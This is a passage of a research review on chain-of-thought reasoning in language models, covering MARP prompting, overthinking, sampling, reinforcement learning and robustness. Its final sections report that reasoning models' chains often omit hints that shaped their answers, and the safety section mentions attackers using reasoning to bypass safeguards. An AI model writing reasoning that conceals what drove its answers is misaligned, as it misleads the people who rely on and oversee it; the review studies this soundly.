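MARP, Complex-CoT and Least-to-Most had all beaten plain chain-of-thought on word problems, though Least-to-Most only slightly. Here all three scored below it. With about 2,300 test questions, a score could shift by about a point by chance, which may explain MARP's deficit.

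Program-of-Thought, the best of the established methods on text, also did worse on images than reasoning in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues found 7% more errors in individual steps and argued that code suits sequential, symbolic reasoning but not spatial relations. Even if a computer runs the program perfectly, the model still has to put the right facts from the picture into it. The combination law explains why removing the calculation limit should help little when perception or knowledge is the bottleneck. It would explain the drop in accuracy only if writing code also made one of the other abilities worse.

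The authors attribute the poor result of Least-to-Most to too many sub-questions, as in the text experiments. Over 43% of its outputs had more than ten. But Least-to-Most also had the best geometry score of any method, 16 points above plain chain-of-thought. Splitting a problem seems to help when the problem has separable parts and to hurt when the difficulty is knowing or recognising something.

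With Complex-CoT, accuracy rose and then fell as the examples gained steps, as it had on GSM8K. The method lost seven points on algebra and did not improve on geometry or the remaining mathematics group. These results do not support the authors' claim that it succeeds on complex mathematics and fails on simpler tasks.

MARP++ is the group's revision of MARP for images. It keeps the limit of five basic operations per step, drops the cap on the size of multiplications, and requires fewer than 15 steps. The model should use both text and image, spread difficult perception over several steps, and use no more specialist knowledge than a step requires. MARP++ beat plain chain-of-thought by five points, more than chance would explain, and improved results in every subject group shown in the table.

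Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the explicit limits on perception and knowledge, but they did not test the instructions one at a time. The gain may come mostly from telling the model to look at the picture more than once. Park and colleagues had the model list what is visible, then interpret the situation, then choose the most plausible answer. Their prompt set no limits on steps or operations, yet it raised GPT-4o from 57.2% to 69.2% on the social questions.

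## Long chains of thought and the reliability of answers

MARP prompts a model to reason in few steps, whereas reasoning models write long chains of thought, trying several approaches and going back over earlier steps. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) surveyed research on this kind of reasoning in *Towards Reasoning Era*. They published the survey in March 2025 and revised it that July, so it predates the 2026 work on overthinking and on what reinforcement learning adds to a model.

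### Short and long chains

The survey defines a short chain of thought by three conditions and a long one by relaxing them. In the table, k is the number of steps, and B_s and B_l are the most steps a model can handle in a short and a long chain.

| Short CoT | Long CoT | The survey's name for the change |
|---|---|---|
| k ≤ B_s | k ≤ B_l, where B_l is much larger | Deep reasoning |
| Each step leads only to the next one | One step can lead to several alternatives | Extensive exploration |
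| No step occurs twice | The chain can return to an earlier step | Feasible reflection |

Suppose a teacher needs exactly 27 pencils, and the shop sells packs of 5 and packs of 6. In a short chain, a model might work out that four packs of 6 make 24, find no pack of three to make up the difference, and conclude that it can't be done. In a long chain, the model would go back to the choice of four packs (reflection) and try other numbers (exploration). Three packs of 6 leave 9 pencils, which can't be made up from packs of 5, but two packs leave 15, which is three packs of 5. The extra attempts and a final check that 12 + 15 = 27 make the chain longer (depth).

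The formal condition for reflection only requires a step to recur, so a model that just kept repeating the same steps would meet it. Chen and colleagues therefore add that the model should evaluate and correct its earlier steps, but long chains do not always achieve this. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tends to keep returning to ways of framing a problem that it has already explored, which hinders its exploration of new ones.

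### Overthinking

Many studies find that accuracy rises as chains get longer and then falls, a pattern known as overthinking. In the survey, Chen and colleagues explain the fall mainly with an idea from the group's earlier work, that an overlong chain takes the model past its reasoning boundary. They also cite research in which the fall is attributed to accumulated errors, and two studies, by Xie and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, that found no significant relation between length and accuracy.

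The boundary explanation of overthinking assumes that unnecessary steps add to the planning load as necessary ones do. It needs this assumption because a reasoning boundary limits how difficult a problem can be, whereas overthinking concerns how much a model writes about a given problem. A sum that needs two steps still needs only two when a model spends forty on it. The rise and fall in accuracy with Complex-CoT fits this assumption but could have other causes.

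Question difficulty may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. Models tend to write longer chains for harder questions, so comparisons across questions mix the effects of length and difficulty. Comparing long and short chains for the same question would be more informative.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied tasks in which a model must track an exact state through a series of operations and one error makes the answer wrong. Accuracy was 78% at 10 steps, 34% at 30 and below 10% at 50. They put the limit at about 20 steps, near the point where accuracy drops to half, which makes it roughly a 50% reasoning boundary. If the error rate per step were fixed, 78% at 10 steps would imply 47% at 30 and 29% at 50, so individual steps seem to have become less reliable as the tasks got longer.

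Guo and colleagues conclude that long reasoning causes the failure and that models should hand such computations to a tool. The accuracy figures support the advice better than the causal claim, because a 50-step task is harder than a 10-step task whatever method the model uses. Marjanović and colleagues offer more direct evidence for the causal claim. They find that DeepSeek-R1 has a "sweet spot", after which further reasoning lowers its performance.

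Long chains of thought have drawbacks even when they do not reduce accuracy. In *Aware First, Think Less*, a later paper from Che's group, Chen, Peng and colleagues start from the observation that long chains are often very redundant, which wastes computing power and delays answers in real-time applications.

### Longer chains or more samples

A user with extra computing power can let the model write one longer chain or have it write several chains and choose among them. The survey calls these vertical and parallel scaling and compares them to resistors wired in series and in parallel. Overthinking limits vertical scaling. Chen and colleagues claim that in parallel scaling, no method of choosing can beat pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right.

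If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and its attempts are independent, at least one of eight samples will be right about 83% of the time. Even a perfect judge could not beat that rate, because in the remaining cases there is no correct answer to choose. The claim that pass@k is the ceiling is therefore true almost by definition. Elsewhere the survey gives the ceiling as "Best-of-N", which it defines as taking the sample with the highest score. But this is itself a way of choosing, and it can do worse than pass@k when the scores are poor.

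The ceiling does not apply to methods that build a new answer from several samples. If one chain has the right plan but an arithmetic error, and another has the wrong plan but the correct result for the same sum, a model could combine them into a correct solution.

The survey also gives a formula for how accuracy grows with the number of samples, N:

accuracy ∝ m / (k/log N + b)²

Here m, k and b are constants that depend on the model, and k is no longer the number of samples. As N increases, k/log N shrinks and accuracy levels off. Halving that term requires squaring the number of samples, for example from 10 to 100 and then from 100 to 10,000. The formula cannot hold for very small N, because log 1 is zero and the accuracy of a single sample would therefore be zero.

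Sampling is most useful when there is a reliable way to check the answers, such as a test suite for a program. The survey cites work in which a model with one billion parameters outperformed one with 405 billion on complex tasks by generating many solutions and selecting among them. Without a good check, a high pass@k may only mean that the correct answer is somewhere among many wrong ones.

### The "aha moment"

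DeepSeek's researchers reported that reinforcement learning, with simple rules for rewarding correct answers, led their model to start reflecting on its own work without being taught to. They called this an "aha moment", and other teams reproduced it. Chen and colleagues contrasted this with a study by Liu and colleagues, who found the same kind of self-reflection in base models before any reinforcement learning. This self-reflection was often superficial and did not necessarily lead to a correct answer. Liu and colleagues attributed the growing length of the chains to reward optimisation, not to self-reflection. Another study in the survey found that the supposed aha moment coincides with more human-sounding language.

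A phrase such as "wait, let me check" is thus poor evidence that the model has checked anything. The survey is inconsistent about how well reflection works. Its introduction to long chains says that reflection "ensures that errors are identified and corrected promptly", but its section on refinement reports that self-correction fails without reliable outside feedback and can make both intermediate and final answers unstable. Research supports the second statement, while the first reads more like a description of what reflection is meant to do.

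### Solving a problem sometimes and solving it dependably

The group's boundary measurements should show what long reasoning has added. Chen and colleagues compared 25 models in 2024 and found that the 10% boundary rose with model size and data quality. Only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, had a 90% boundary above zero.

Progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o had also raised the 10% boundary much more than the 90% one. But OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had a 90% boundary almost three times that of the other models. Chen and colleagues attributed this to reinforcement learning and the extra reasoning o1 does before it answers, though they had no version of o1 without these to compare it with.

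For the 2025 paper, the group built BIGGSM++, a harder version of BIGGSM for testing reasoning models. In the introduction, Chen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised the 10% boundary about a hundredfold and had little effect on the 90% boundary. This is nearly the reverse of what they had found for o1. It is also hard to reconcile with their results section, where they write that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning affect the 90% boundary more strongly than ordinary improvements do. They also report there that DeepSeek-R1 improved fairly evenly at both boundaries, while o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, improved mainly at the 10% boundary.

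Some of this may be loose wording. DeepSeek-R1's gains could be more balanced than o3-mini's and still be lopsided. Also, if a base model starts with a 90% boundary of zero, as every open model did in 2024, its improvement can't be expressed as a multiple. But the statements about the 90% boundary conflict, and the sentence that should clarify them is too garbled to interpret.

If reinforcement learning mainly raises the 10% boundary, a model will occasionally solve much harder problems than before. At a success rate of 10%, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of including a correct answer, which helps a programmer who can test them all. Someone who asks once and cannot check the answer will still usually get a wrong one. Raising the 90% boundary would help that person too, because they could rely on a single answer for a wider range of problems.

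Chen and colleagues suggest that the contrast appears in standard tests, with DeepSeek-R1 better on the medium-difficulty MATH benchmark and o3-mini equal or better on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. In the scores collected in their survey, however, the AIME comparison depends on how much reasoning effort the user selected for o3-mini. It scored 60.0%, 79.6% or 87.3% on the 2024 competition depending on that setting, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%.

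### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can solve?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also use the term "reasoning boundary", but for the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image questions. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

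Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it can solve. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, however, extended that range.

This result and a hundredfold rise in the 10% boundary can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 15%, moving it past the 10% threshold. The base model already had a better than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so Yue and colleagues' measure would barely change.

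Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the limit and a way around it in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The usual training method samples a group of solutions to each problem, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and favors those that score above the group's average. When a problem is beyond the model's reach, every solution scores 0, so none is above the average and the model learns nothing from it.

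To remedy this, they sampled 256 solutions to each training problem and picked 20 problems that the model rarely or never solved. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning, and ran this cycle three times. Across five models, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

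The result does not fully rebut Yue and colleagues, because the new ideas could have come from the teacher, and they had already found that a teacher helps. Cai and colleagues also cite more direct replies, including work in which reinforcement learning alone, run for longer and carefully controlled, extended the range of problems a model could solve. Their own experiments used only models with seven or eight billion parameters. Neither paper provides much evidence about the limits of today's strongest systems.

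### Safety and small changes to the question

According to the survey's section on safety, very long chains can overload a model and lead to errors, hallucinations or unsafe outputs. The survey also describes how the abilities that make a model better at reasoning open new ways to attack it. For example, attackers can provoke pointless reasoning or use the reasoning process to get around a model's safeguards. Marjanović and colleagues likewise found serious safety weaknesses in DeepSeek-R1 compared with a model without its reasoning training.

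The evidence for overload is weaker than the evidence for attacks. Chen and colleagues cite their 2024 boundary paper, but that paper measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were safe. Correctness and safety are separate, because a model can give a harmless wrong answer beyond its boundary or harmful advice well inside it.

Che is also a co-author of a theoretical paper on a more everyday problem, that rewording a question can change the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, report that more reasoning steps reduce the effect of such changes but cannot remove it. Wang and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They treat reasoning as a process in which each step uses the question and the result of the previous step, and derive this limit:

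‖ε_K‖ ≤ (Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) ‖δ‖

Here δ is the change to the question and ε_K is the resulting change after K steps. The constant γ, assumed to be below 1, limits how much of a change in one step carries over to the next. C limits the direct effect of the question on each step, and A is the largest change in the first step relative to δ. As K grows, the expression in brackets approaches C/(1 − γ), which is not zero.

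By Wang and colleagues' own definitions, the limit rises towards this value as steps are added, although they say it falls. The first step has no earlier result to work from, so only the question can affect it, and A cannot be larger than C. With γ = 0.5 and both A and C equal to 1, the expression is 1.5 after one step and 1.75 after two, and it climbs towards 2. An upper limit also cannot prove that some effect must remain, since the true effect could be anywhere below it. They make a better case for that conclusion informally, arguing that if the change turns one question into a different one, no amount of reasoning will recover the answer to the original.

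The experiments used models of seven or eight billion parameters and chains of up to 16 steps. Wang and colleagues asked a model each question using many differently worded prompts and measured how much the answers varied, on a scale where 0 means they were all the same. They report that variation fell as the number of steps increased, as they had predicted.

Rewording a question is a reasonable way to expose an unreliable answer, but their results also show that stable answers are not necessarily correct. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Llama 3.1 had a variation score of 0.467 and an average accuracy of 26.6%. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a lower variation score of 0.371, but its accuracy was only 28.5%. Qwen3, the most consistent of the four models at 0.214, was still wrong on more than 60% of the questions.

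### Correct answers and truthful chains

A chain of thought can contain invalid steps even when its final answer is correct. Liu, Lu and Wei's *Survey on Hallucination in Reasoning Large Language Model* discusses this problem in education, where it is especially awkward because a student may be there to learn the steps. The steps may also be valid but unfaithful, meaning that they do not show how the model reached its answer.

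Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers came from valid reasoning. They took GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time and read the chains that ended in a correct answer. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the harder AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, respectively. This suggests that most of the successes were not lucky guesses. But a problem counted even if only one of its chains was valid, so the share of all correct answers that came with valid reasoning may be lower.

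Faithfulness is harder to test because researchers can't directly observe how a model arrived at an answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested it by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The chains that left it out were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so greater length did not indicate greater faithfulness.

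A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to complete a long calculation. Chains for difficult problems could therefore be more faithful than these figures suggest. Experiments cited in the survey support this possibility, since they found a causal link between intermediate steps and final answers. However, a chain can affect the answer and still leave out other factors that influenced it.

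Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to encourage faithfulness. The reward typically depends on whether the final answer is correct, so a chain that misrepresents the model's reasoning gets the same reward as one that describes it accurately. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, describes this problem.

Readers can most safely treat a chain as a set of claims to check. If every step of a proof is valid, the proof is sound however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more when the reader wants to know why a model recommended one job applicant over another, because a plausible justification could hide the real reason. Some efficiency methods in the survey would remove even this imperfect evidence by moving the intermediate steps from text into the model's internal numerical states, which users cannot read.
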